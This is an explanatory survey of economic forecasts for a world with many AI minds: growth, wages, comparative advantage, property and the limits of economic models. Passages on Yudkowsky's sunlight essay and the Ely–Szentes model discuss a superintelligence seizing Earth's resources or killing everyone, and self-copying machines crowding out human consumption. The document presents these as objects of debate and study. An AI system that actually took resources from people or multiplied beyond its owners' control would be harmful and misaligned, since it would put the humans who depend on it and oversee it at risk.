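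## What does economics predict for a world of many machine minds?

Economists have much more to say about a world of many separate minds than about a world with a single mind. Bostrom calls a world multipolar if it contains several independent powers and none controls the rest. Hanson has made the most detailed forecast of such a world. Since the early 1990s, he has studied what ordinary economic theory implies if people can manufacture minds, and he states each step of his argument explicitly enough to check.

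### Three eras of growth

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) begins with three eras of human history, each with its own fairly steady rate of growth. During roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million. Farming began some 10,000 years ago, and industry within the past few centuries.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings |
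|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Each change of era took less time than the economy had previously needed to double once. Hanson inferred that another jump was possible, after which the world economy would double every week to month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so his range is faster than his own evidence suggests. He thought that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break from the trend. It might then grow a million-fold in two more years. Without large gains in efficiency, that would take over a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth.

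Two jumps are a very small sample, and Hanson acknowledged that the evidence becomes more speculative the further back it goes. The evidence for when the next jump will come is even weaker. If each era lasts about as many doublings as the others, the next jump is already overdue. If the industrial era instead resembles the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, the jump should come around 2075. The article opened with Hanson saying that he expected another jump, but he complained on his blog that his last draft had said only that one "may follow".

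He had been more doubtful ten years earlier. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that investors compete for the best projects so early that they use up most of the extra profit. A technology that improved only some projects might therefore not raise growth at all. To cause explosive growth, it would have to raise the return on even the worst project still thought worth funding, and so improve almost every kind of investment. Even free electricity would do little in the short run, because most of what consumers pay for is its delivery. He doubted that any single invention could improve investment so broadly, but thought all new technology combined might do so by about 2150.

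The 2008 article suggested that inventing a cheap replacement for human labour would affect nearly everything, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

### Cheap copies of a mind

Hanson expected this replacement to be a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as the original would. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, then model how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, without needing to understand how the brain thinks. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less.

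Machines have taken over human tasks for centuries without causing growth to explode, but Hanson argued that emulations would be different. He pictured the economy's tasks as a landscape, with those that people do best on high ground and those that machines do best under the sea. As machines improve, the water rises and people lose the flooded tasks, but the remaining tasks become more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised that of machinists and designers. So far the gains have outweighed the losses. But an emulation would be about as good as a person at most tasks, so a small fall in its cost would flood a wide range of jobs at once.

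Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories can make machine workers much faster than parents can raise human ones. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of workers would fall at the same rate. Greater use of computers would also make them improve faster.

AI developers have since got much further by training models on text than anyone has by scanning brains. Hanson's guess about the technology therefore looks wrong, but his growth forecast requires only machines that can do most mental work about as well as people and are cheap to copy.

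### Wages at the cost of a machine

The cheap copying that speeds up growth would also push wages down. Suppose an emulation costs $1 an hour to run, and employers pay $20 for an hour of its work. Anyone who makes another copy gains $19 an hour, so people keep making them. If each doubling of the workforce cuts the wage by a quarter, the wage falls to $1 when there are about 1,350 times as many workers as at the start. Another copy would then earn only enough to cover its running cost. Economic growth might raise the wage again, but owners would respond by making more copies.

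A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker in existence. For much of history, human wages stayed near subsistence because population grew whenever food became more plentiful. A population of software could double in minutes if there were hardware to run it, whereas human populations take decades. Hanson thought an emulation's wage would pay for a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, a few watts of power and an internet connection, which is too little for a human to live on.

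He argued that the result would be much the same whether emulations were slaves, illegal workers, free minds renting their bodies or free minds in debt, because in each case somebody would gain by making another worker. He thought copying would be so profitable that a ban would create a huge black market unless governments enforced it strictly worldwide. A singleton could do so, but rival powers would each have a reason to cheat.

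Owners of land, and of businesses that build or supply the machines, would do very well. If the economy doubled every month and investments kept pace, $10,000 would grow to about $41 million in a year. Hanson concluded that even a small part of this wealth should let people live comfortably, if they owned some of it and could keep it.

Robin Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* works out the copying argument from the emulation's side. An emulation considering making a copy would ask whether the copy could pay for its own hardware, and whether it would rather exist on those terms than not exist. Even if most emulations refused, the few that agreed would multiply, and their copies would lower everyone else's wages.

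Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting society of emulations, which he calls "ems", in detail. Most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people, whom employers chose for their productivity. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human and lives in one of a few very dense cities. For a short task, it can make a copy of itself that works for some hours and then ends or retires. Humans live on their investments. The era might last only a year or two, though it would seem like a thousand years or more to the ems.

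The details of em social life are much less secure than the wage forecast. Hanson's ems gossip, fall in love and form clans because they are copies of people, and Yudkowsky's complaint about black boxes that resemble humans applies to all of this. The wage forecast depends only on somebody being able to copy workers cheaply and profiting from it. Vinge noticed the difference too, praising the 2008 article for its "spectacular insights" and for avoiding much of the "distracting weirdness", but he thought that weirdness "necessarily leaks" into its later part.

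Bostrom reached similar conclusions about wages in *Superintelligence* (2014). If cheap substitutes for human workers arrived quickly, regulation was light and the law protected property, human wages would be about equal to the cost of the substitutes. Nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, including the owners of the AI. People without capital would depend on charity or redistribution, which could be generous because total income would be so large.

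He also asked how a society could keep its minds from living at the edge of subsistence. Suppose a public fund divides 1,000 units of energy a day equally among ten minds, so each gets 100 but needs only one to run. A mind that copies itself then collects two shares, so the population grows until 1,000 minds receive one unit each. If parents instead had to provide for their copies out of their own share, those that made no copies would keep their 100 units.

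Competition might have worse effects than poverty. Bostrom worried that it could favour minds that cannot feel pleasure, or perhaps are not conscious at all, leaving a civilisation with advanced technology and nobody to enjoy it. He also thought a multipolar world might not last, because its members might later form a singleton.

### Restrepo's model

Hanson and Bostrom argued mostly in words. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reached several of the same conclusions with a formal model. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI can do any kind of work, including physical work through robots, if it has enough compute. Compute here means the total computation the economy can perform each second. It keeps growing but is always finite, so somebody must decide what to use it for.

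He divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work** has to expand if output is to keep growing. Otherwise its price rises without limit. Possible examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science.
- **Supplementary work** can stay fixed while output grows without limit, and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, judging and perhaps academic economics.

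Machines eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work. If only people did some essential task, the limited number of people would hold back everything else, and the owners of compute would gain by using some of it for that task. Machines may never take over some supplementary work, because compute is more valuable elsewhere.

A simplified example shows what happens to output and wages. Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of design and one unit of repair, and a person can do one unit of either in a day. Without AI, a hundred people would split evenly between the two tasks and produce 50 units a day, or half a unit per person.

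Now suppose that AI can do a unit of design with 1 unit of compute and a unit of repair with 3. The people should all do repairs, because each of them then saves 3 units of compute instead of 1. Together they save 300. Making a unit of output entirely by machine takes 4 units of compute, so once there are at least 100 units of compute, daily output is

(compute + 300) ÷ 4

Restrepo describes this as output becoming linear in compute. Each extra unit of compute adds a quarter of a unit of output, however much compute there already is. Before AGI, people and machines made each other more productive, but afterward their contributions just add up.

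The formula also determines the wage. A person's daily work replaces 3 units of compute, which could produce three-quarters of a unit of output. Employers will not pay more than that, because renting the compute would be cheaper, and competition stops them paying less. The wage has therefore risen from half a unit to three-quarters, but it will not rise again. With 1,000 units of compute, output is 325 and the hundred workers receive 75 of it, or 23%. With a million units, output is about 250,000 and they still receive 75, or 0.03%. Labour's share of income tends to zero as compute grows, even though pay does not fall.

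Pay for supplementary work also cannot stay above the cost of the compute that could do it, because employers would automate the work.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹, and that they might one day reach 10⁵⁴. By these figures, today's computers match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, and compute would have to double about 16 to 23 times to equal the brains of everyone alive. Labour's share of income might therefore fall slowly at first. On the website Empiricrafting, the hosts of the economics podcast *Justified Posteriors* conclude that it will probably stay above zero for centuries.

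His model also does not support an infinite explosion of growth. If ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, machines that do science make output grow faster than compute, but only by a fixed multiple, so growth would explode only if the supply of compute did. When compute grows at 20% a year, for example, output might grow at 30%.

### Why the wage forecasts differ

Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before it, while Hanson expects pay too low to live on. Restrepo imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they used to by the old methods. If they earned less than that outside the zone, the economy would be wasting their labour, which competitive markets would not allow.

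The proof holds only if labour and compute are the sole scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the machines for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, though that would not reassure workers who rent their land.

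In Hanson's forecast, tightly packed emulations pay enormous rents, so people competing with them for space and power might be unable to afford either. His dispute with Restrepo is therefore largely about how much land and energy people need, and how much of the supply machines would use. Hanson's forecast would become more likely than Restrepo's as machines approached the energy limits described earlier.

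Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, explains the history of wages by what was scarcest at the time. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarcest, so landlords were rich and workers lived near subsistence. Machines then made labor the scarcest resource, and workers' pay rose about twentyfold in advanced countries. If AI ends the scarcity of labor, the gains will go to the owners of whatever is scarcest next, which may be energy or rare minerals. Korinek thinks that no economic law requires new technology to create well-paid jobs, and that an economy of machines could run without human workers or customers.

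Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the transition to AGI. In their model, wages first rise because people are scarce and still needed for some tasks. Past a certain level of automation, so few tasks need people that workers are no longer scarce, and wages fall suddenly even though machines cannot yet do everything. In one simulation, this happened when machines could do about 80% of tasks. The fall is compatible with Restrepo's result, which compares wages after AGI with those in a world without it, because wages could rise well above the old level and then drop only part of the way back.

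Economists disagree more about whether AI will ever do all the work than about what would happen if it did. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but that was for AI that takes over a modest share of tasks. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham uses a standard growth model to work out what happens if the number of human-equivalent machines doubles every year. When labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce raises output by about 59% at first, and by 100% once there is twice as much equipment too. Output would soon double about every year until land, energy or minerals ran short.

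Cunningham contrasts this with a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts considered a future where AI surpassed humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They expected this to add only about 1.5% to economic growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with a future of slow progress. He finds this hard to explain, even by delays in adopting AI. If an economy's potential output doubled every year, its actual output would soon do the same, even if it closed only 3.5% of the gap between the two each year. The experts may have assumed that people would still be essential to some kinds of work. If so, they were not forecasting the effects of AGI as Restrepo defines it.

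### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

The usual economic reason for optimism about human jobs is comparative advantage, the principle, dating back to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both, taking 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours instead of 26, and Sylvania works 45 hours instead of 50.

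Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, applies comparative advantage to AI. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor could produce $200. The AI is the better doctor, but it would produce $1,000 more as an engineer, so it should do the engineering while the human treats patients. Smith doesn't think cheaper AI would change this, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for its compute. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly points out that people are limited by their time and AI by compute.

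Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that this reasoning assumes a worker cannot be in two places at once. A human engineer who sees a patient has to stop engineering, but an AI engineer can start another copy of itself to see the patient. The cost of using AI as a doctor is then only the cost of running the extra copy. If the copy costs $2 an hour to run, and an hour with a human doctor is worth a fifth as much to the patient as an hour with the AI, the human can charge at most 40 cents an hour.

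Faster machines would reduce human wages much further. Suppose a machine that costs $2 an hour to run can do a person's hour of work in one second. An employer can buy that second for about $0.0006, so the person can earn no more than that for the hour. Trade still benefits both sides, because the employer saves a little and the person earns something instead of nothing. But eight hours of work would earn less than half a cent, which wouldn't cover the energy a human body needs. A body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost 24 cents, even if somebody could turn electricity into food without loss.

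*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage shows who should do which task but does not guarantee anyone enough pay to live on. The principle applies to everyone, yet about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* says that its author has conceded that there is no such guarantee. Kulveit adds that pay could even be zero, because employers might find it too much trouble to deal with workers who think so slowly and cannot understand how machines communicate, just as nobody today employs five-year-olds.

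Smith could reply that an extra copy needs chips, and the supply of chips at any given moment is limited. When chips are short, their rent reflects the best use anyone has for them and may be far above what they cost to make. His argument is therefore strong as long as demand for compute exceeds supply. But high rents encourage people to build more chips, which over time pushes the price of compute back towards its production cost.

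According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models. The world has several billion human workers, so compute may well be scarce enough to protect some jobs for now. But Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

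Smith says good jobs are possible, though not guaranteed, if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, as a shortage of chip factories would. A shortage of energy would be more dangerous because people need energy too, and the owners of AI might bid up its price until others could not afford food or heating. He therefore favours some limit on the energy and land that data centres can use, and expects most governments to step in before people starve.

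People might also do well without decent wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) warned that AGI could make human labour worth less than it costs to stay alive. Nine months later, in *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that most people would probably still be much better off, because they also earn money from investments. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in persuading readers. Hanson reached the same conclusion in 2008, and both arguments depend on people owning assets.

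### Would a superintelligence buy sunlight from us?

Horses are the standard example of workers whom comparative advantage did not save. The number of horses in Europe has fallen by about 90% since 1890 because a horse came to cost more to keep than its work was worth. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in pulling carts. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo's principle never applied to them. The principle is that trade leaves each side no worse off than it would be without trade, which assumes that both sides are free to refuse. Horses could not refuse because they did not own themselves.

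Yudkowsky uses this point in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) against people who think that superintelligences would leave us alone because the solar system has so many other resources. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for us and lose almost none of the light. But the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is about $77, and he will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

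We might not be able to buy the sunlight either. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted it that much and couldn't get one for less. Similarly, we would have to use the Earth's sunlight to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if we could. The arithmetic of comparative advantage also assumes that both sides survive, and ignores the possibility that one will take the other's land. European settlers could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but they often thought they would gain more by taking the land.

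Readers raised several objections to the essay on LessWrong, where it was titled *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). One was that the Arnault comparison is unfair. He won't give $77 to everyone who asks, but he has given about $100 million to charity and might well spend $77 to save a harmless species from extinction. We would also be asking to keep something we already have rather than to receive a gift.

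Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, has argued that superintelligences might care about us a little, and that this may be enough if sparing us would take so little of their resources. Another reader answered that it may not be enough, because an AI willing to give up a dollar for each of us would not keep the Earth intact if that cost it two dollars each. Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea that we would be safe even if an AI did not care about people, so his argument does not rule out an AI that does.

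Other readers objected that taking the sunlight would also use up resources, because people would fight back. If a war used up even a billionth of the superintelligence's income, it would lose about twice what our sunlight is worth to it. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone before anyone could respond, using almost no resources. It might also have other reasons to attack, such as wanting the matter in the Earth or fearing that we would build a rival to it.

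Trade between people and superintelligences would therefore depend on what we had to sell and on how hard or risky it was to rob us. Economists can analyse a choice between trade and conquest, but Ricardo's principle applies only when conquest has already been ruled out.

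## Which assumptions of present-day economics could fail?

Economists who expect comparative advantage to protect human jobs assume that a worker cannot be in two places at once. Kulveit objects to this, and thinks most economic models of life after AGI rest on many such assumptions, which economists rarely state because they have always been true of people. In his February 2026 essay, he describes economic reasoning as squeezing a complicated world into perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, but economists chose what to leave out with a human economy in mind. He does not claim that superintelligent minds would escape scarcity, but he thinks people who rely on these models may end up more confused than people who admit they don't know.

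### Do only humans consume?

In standard models, production ultimately serves human wants. Firms seek profit, but the profit goes to people who spend it. The owners are still human even in the extreme forecast of *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), in which full automation brings ever-growing inequality and the descendants of today's most patient AI investors control the galaxies.

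Kulveit answered defenders of that essay with a hypothetical case. A wealthy philanthropist sets up a foundation, run by AIs, whose only mission is to make scientific progress. It keeps its intellectual property and reinvests what it earns. The philanthropist gives no person control over it, because people would be less reliable guardians, though he may come to regret this. The AIs do exactly what he asked, yet no human receives any of the income. Kulveit thinks that if AIs own capital and spend it on their own goals, economists should probably count that spending as consumption.

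National accounts have no category for spending by AIs. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts final goods, which somebody wants for their own sake, and leaves out intermediate goods, which firms use up in making something else. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai*, compares the problem to slavery. A slave owner's accounts would presumably treat the slaves' food as an input, like petrol for a tractor. If the slaves became legally free but lived just as before, the same food would become a final good, and GDP would jump although nobody ate better. Byrnes concludes that we should ask how many AIs there are and what they are doing, and not worry much about whether their spending counts as final or intermediate.

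The choice of column matters more when economists judge whether an outcome is good. According to the first welfare theorem, competitive markets reach a result that nobody can improve for one person without making another worse off, provided that certain conditions hold. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for a world in which each AI is one of four things:

- a tool
- a delegate that chooses on someone's behalf
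- an agent, whose welfare counts because it runs its own economic affairs
- a welfare subject, whose welfare counts because it may be conscious or able to feel

The restated theorem holds if, among other things, markets or institutions deal with manipulation and with delegates that pursue the wrong aims. But whether an outcome is efficient can depend on labels, such as whether an AI counts as a tool or a welfare subject. Suppose the owner of an AI switches it off at night, although running it would cost nobody anything. This wastes nothing if the AI is a tool, but it is inefficient if the AI is a welfare subject that would rather keep running, because leaving it on would help it and hurt no one. Economists can work out what follows from each label, but their theory does not establish which is correct.

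### Preferences that somebody else can change

Economists usually take people's wants as given and fairly stable. Kulveit's counterexample is a five-year-old whose parents can usually change her preferences, sometimes by coercion but often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. People dealing with far more capable minds might be in the child's position, and Kulveit suggests imagining a macroeconomics of people aged ten and under. Laws could protect adults' minds as they now protect children's, but economists could then no longer assume that people are the best judges of their own interests.

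A milder form of the problem already exists. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argued in a March 2026 speech (Australian Treasury, 2026) that AI weakens the signals economists use to interpret behaviour, including the choices from which they infer what people want. If an AI assistant picks your holiday, your booking is weaker evidence of your tastes.

AIs may also have unstable preferences. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports that language models chose much as textbook consumers do in several experiments, but that other work questioned whether they have stable preferences at all. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about today's models and almost no evidence about a superintelligence. Hadfield and Koh, both economists, reject the idea of keeping existing economic models and just relabelling some of the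 humans as AIs.

Economists usually take preferences as given, but that assumption could fail if people can choose the preferences of the AIs that bargain for them. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. If they split the difference, the price is $80. A seller who sends an AI that truly will not go below $90 can expect about $95. But if the buyer also sends an AI, and it refuses to go above $70, there is no sale, and they lose a combined gain of $40. Economists can still analyse this as a game in which each side first chooses its AI's preferences.

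### Counting minds that can copy themselves

Models of competition assume that we can count the competitors. Kulveit thinks this may be impossible with AIs, which can copy themselves, split, merge or run in many instances at once. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) presents the ability to create or end agents instantly as an advantage, because the number of sellers could follow demand exactly. That ability also makes the number of sellers a poor guide to how much competition there is.

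Regulators often measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. Ten firms with 10% each score 1,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If all ten firms let copies of the same AI set their prices, and the copies behave as one seller, the score should be 100 squared, or 10,000, the same as for a monopoly. According to Hadfield and Koh, even separate pricing algorithms have learned in experiments to keep prices above the competitive level.

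Copying can also make prices less informative. Suppose a thousand AI shoppers each misjudge how much coffee their owners want by about 10%. If their mistakes are independent, most cancel out, and total demand is off by only about 0.3%. If the shoppers are copies that all make the same mistake, total demand is off by the full 10%, and the price of coffee reflects less accurately how much people want it.

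Governments have made people easier to count, and might do the same for AIs. Hadfield and Koh note that the Qin rulers of ancient China imposed surnames on their subjects as early as the fourth century BC, partly to tax them. A registry could record which AIs share a design, an owner or a memory. But someone would need the power to make superintelligent minds register, and the records could quickly become outdated if those minds merged.

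### How large would firms be?

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from one another. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find sellers, agree on terms and enforce contracts. Running a firm also has costs, because managers have to coordinate the staff. A firm therefore grows until doing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it.

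Kulveit argues that AI may cut both the cost of managing production inside a firm and the cost of buying from suppliers, so nobody can say in advance whether firms will make more themselves or buy more. Suppose a carmaker makes its own seats because managing the work costs $60 per car, while finding and contracting with a supplier would cost $80. If AI cuts the cost of finding and contracting to $10, the carmaker should buy its seats if the management cost falls to $30, but keep making them if it falls to $5.

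Economists disagree about whether AI will do more to reduce the cost of using markets or the cost of running firms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make searching, communicating and contracting cheaper, though agents might also clog markets with requests and make prices harder to compare. Hadfield and Koh emphasise costs inside firms, where the usual obstacles to growth, such as slow communication and unmotivated staff, seem particular to humans. In one model they describe, combining different kinds of expertise gradually becomes cheaper for firms, and the economy suddenly switches from many specialised firms to a few giants operating in every industry.

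Of the assumptions Kulveit lists, this one would matter least if it failed. Coase's comparison would still apply, and only the firm sizes it predicts would be in doubt.

### Are AIs capital or labour?

Introductory courses divide the sources of production into capital, which people own and accumulate, and labour, which people do and nobody can own. A tractor is capital because it raises a farmer's productivity but makes almost no decisions. AIs might not fit this division, because they could multiply like capital, work like labour and invent things like scientists, and they could belong to people or to themselves. Kulveit notes that the division was already unclear in slave economies.

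The label can reverse a forecast. A common textbook formula is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A worker's wage, which equals what one more worker would add to output, is then proportional to the cube root of K ÷ L. An economist who treats the arrival of AI as an eightfold increase in capital will predict that wages double. One who treats it as an eightfold increase in labour will predict that they halve. A comment under Byrnes's essay quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as thinking that AI is not well described as more labour, more capital or better technology, "though it is some of each".

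Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, responded to Kulveit's essay by agreeing with most of it and offering a replacement. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, write

output = F(X, S)

Hardware (X) is everything that performs physical action, including human muscles, machines and computer chips. Software (S) is the instructions for that action, whether they come from a human brain or a computer program. If either is missing, output is zero. Within each category, people and machines can replace one another. For example, a taxi needs a car and something to steer it, but either a driver or a program can steer.

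If machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, hardware (X) is capital and software (S) is labour, so the textbook model is a special case of the new one. The new model also shows why the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence that new jobs will always appear. Machines took over physical work and people moved into jobs that needed thinking, which tells us little about what happens when machines can do the thinking too. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a summary for AI safety readers, Growiec expects that AI able to do all essential thinking would make the economy grow perhaps ten times as fast, while labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

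In its basic form, the framework assumes that raw materials and energy are so cheap that they never limit production. This may be reasonable for the next few decades. But an economy that doubled every month would run short of energy almost at once, so the framework would have to account for such limits before it could describe life after a Singularity.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, keep capital and human labour but add "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can build and own. They ask when automation could pay for itself without workers' savings. Suppose national income is 100 and further automation takes 20 of investment. Owners of machines save 40% of their income and workers save 10%. If owners earn 40 and workers 60, the owners save only 16, and the workers' savings of 6 cover the remaining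 4. Once the owners earn 50, they can cover the 20 themselves. If automation cut national income to 95 but raised the owners' income to 55, they would save 22. Automation could therefore become easier to finance while it shrank the economy.

### Ten assumptions at 60% each

Kulveit calls a consideration crucial if it can reverse a result. He asks us to imagine an analysis that takes the usual view on ten crucial questions, with a 60% chance of being right on each. The chance of being right on all ten is

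0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. The 60% is an illustration, not an estimate. He also gave rough odds for two real examples, putting the central assumptions of Acemoglu's 2024 forecast at about one in a thousand and those of Trammell and Patel's essay at about one in a hundred.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose there is an even chance that people keep control of AI. If they do, each assumption has a 95% chance of holding, and if they don't, 25%. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 30%, fifty times the figure from multiplying. Kulveit notes that assumptions can also conflict. Some economists assume that comparative advantage will protect workers and also that AIs are machines anyone can buy and copy, although copying undermines that protection. With ten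 assumptions at 60% each, the chance that all ten hold could be anything from zero to 60%, depending on how they are related.

Kulveit also assumes that one failed assumption is enough to overturn a result. One reader asked him for a conclusion that fails once AIs consume or can influence what people want, and thought that forecasts of explosive growth and a shrinking labour share would survive. The reader is right about Restrepo's result, because in the example with design and repair, the workers' share of output shrinks as compute grows, whoever buys the output. The objection is weaker for Trammell and Patel's claim about who will own the galaxies, which Kulveit's foundation would upset directly.

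### How economists have responded

Kulveit thinks economists should either consider everything that might matter, including governance and military technology, or build a narrow model and say clearly where it stops applying. He objects to narrow models that people repeat as general forecasts. Some of the work he criticizes already meets his standard. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) began their slides for *The Coasean Singularity?* by stating their assumptions that, even with transformative AI, people will still have wants and will use markets to satisfy some of them, so readers who disagree can see where. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, took a similar approach to Trammell and Patel's argument. He kept losing track of it, so he separated out questions such as how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out.

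Growiec blamed the profession's habits. He wrote that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and journal editors avoid risk, so economists can publish small changes to an old model much more easily than a new one. One commenter under Byrnes's essay argued instead that economists ignore AIs that might start companies or launch coups because they don't expect AI to have those abilities, not because the word "capital" has confused them. If so, economists might change their models quickly once they changed their minds about AI.

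Rebuilt models disagree, however. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes the scarce resource is people's capacity to check machines' work, while Growiec and colleagues expect growth to depend on computing power. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) treats AIs and people alike as economic agents and finds that, in any equilibrium, far more powerful agents bring no economic benefit to weaker ones, which contradicts the usual lesson of comparative advantage. The disagreement supports Kulveit's view that the assumptions largely determine the results.

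Robbins limited economics to human behaviour, but replacing "human" with "purposeful" would extend it to any mind with ends and limited means. Some evidence suggests that such minds would behave in ways economists recognise. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents with limited resources needed energy to keep running. Without any economic instructions, they produced things, traded, gave one another temporary support and negotiated over opportunities. But language models learn from human writing, including economics textbooks, so the agents may have been repeating what they had read about people.

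### When would there be nothing left to analyse?

Economists have started to write the new models required for AIs that consume and AIs that are both capital and labour. Minds that merge are a greater problem for theories of competition, but if they merge completely, they become a single chooser with limited energy, which economists can still study.

The loss of stable preferences would do far more damage. Suppose a mind prefers telescopes to music, music to mathematics, and mathematics to telescopes. It would give up a little energy to swap mathematics for music, a little more to swap music for telescopes, and more again to get back to mathematics. It could repeat this cycle until it had no energy left. Its energy would be limited, but no shadow price would describe what another unit was worth to it, because it would not be pursuing anything consistently. Competition would tend to remove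 such a mind, since rivals could exploit it, but a singleton would have no rivals.

If many minds had no consistent aims, an economist could still study which of them would multiply. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they wear out, and nobody can reliably tell them from the others. If one machine in a thousand were a mutant, mutants increased by 10% a year, and the rest only replaced themselves, about 93% of the machines would be mutants after a century. In Ely and Szentes's model, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on how fast the machines copy themselves, not on their aims, so the method is closer to evolutionary biology than to Robbins's study of choice.

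## Would today's property and savings still count?

Economics might remain relevant after a Singularity even if nobody still owned what they own today, because a system of property can survive while its owners lose their holdings. England still had landowners, rents and courts after the Norman conquest of 1066. But by 1086 English people held only about 5% of the land, because William the Conqueror and his followers had taken most of the rest.

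### Arguments on the Extropians list

In September 1996, Dan Clemmensen told the Extropians email list that molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would let anyone with a design, some matter and some energy drop out of the global economy and live lavishly. In *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology* (1996), Hanson saw two problems with this. Copies of human minds might multiply until there was too little land and sunlight for everyone to do it. Other people also might not respect the drop-outs' property rights "if their military technology is far below par". So even Hanson, a leading advocate of the view that economics would outlast a Singularity, made ownership depend on military strength.

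In *Re: A Challenge To All Extropians* (Clemmensen, 1998), Clemmensen argued that talk of rich and poor assumes a fairly slow transition. If nanotechnology or AI made goods almost free overnight, money would be useful only as raw material for the machines, with "exactly the same value as dirt". People comfortable with new technology might be the ones who did well. He expected a "snap transition" of this kind, in which a superintelligence would suddenly appear and do whatever it wanted.

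O'Regan (1999), in *Re: Property Rights*, claimed that a Singularity must leave our ideas of property and free markets "in tatters", along with most other concepts of Western culture. A list member called Mark answered that the system had "worked well for four and a half billion years". O'Regan replied that if lasting a long time made something right, people who hoped to improve on human nature should give up and leave the job to evolution. He suggested that groups could lend resources to whoever asked for them, as a public library lends books. Mark asked what would happen when somebody demanded a brain the size of Jupiter, refused to return a loan or simply took over the neighbours.

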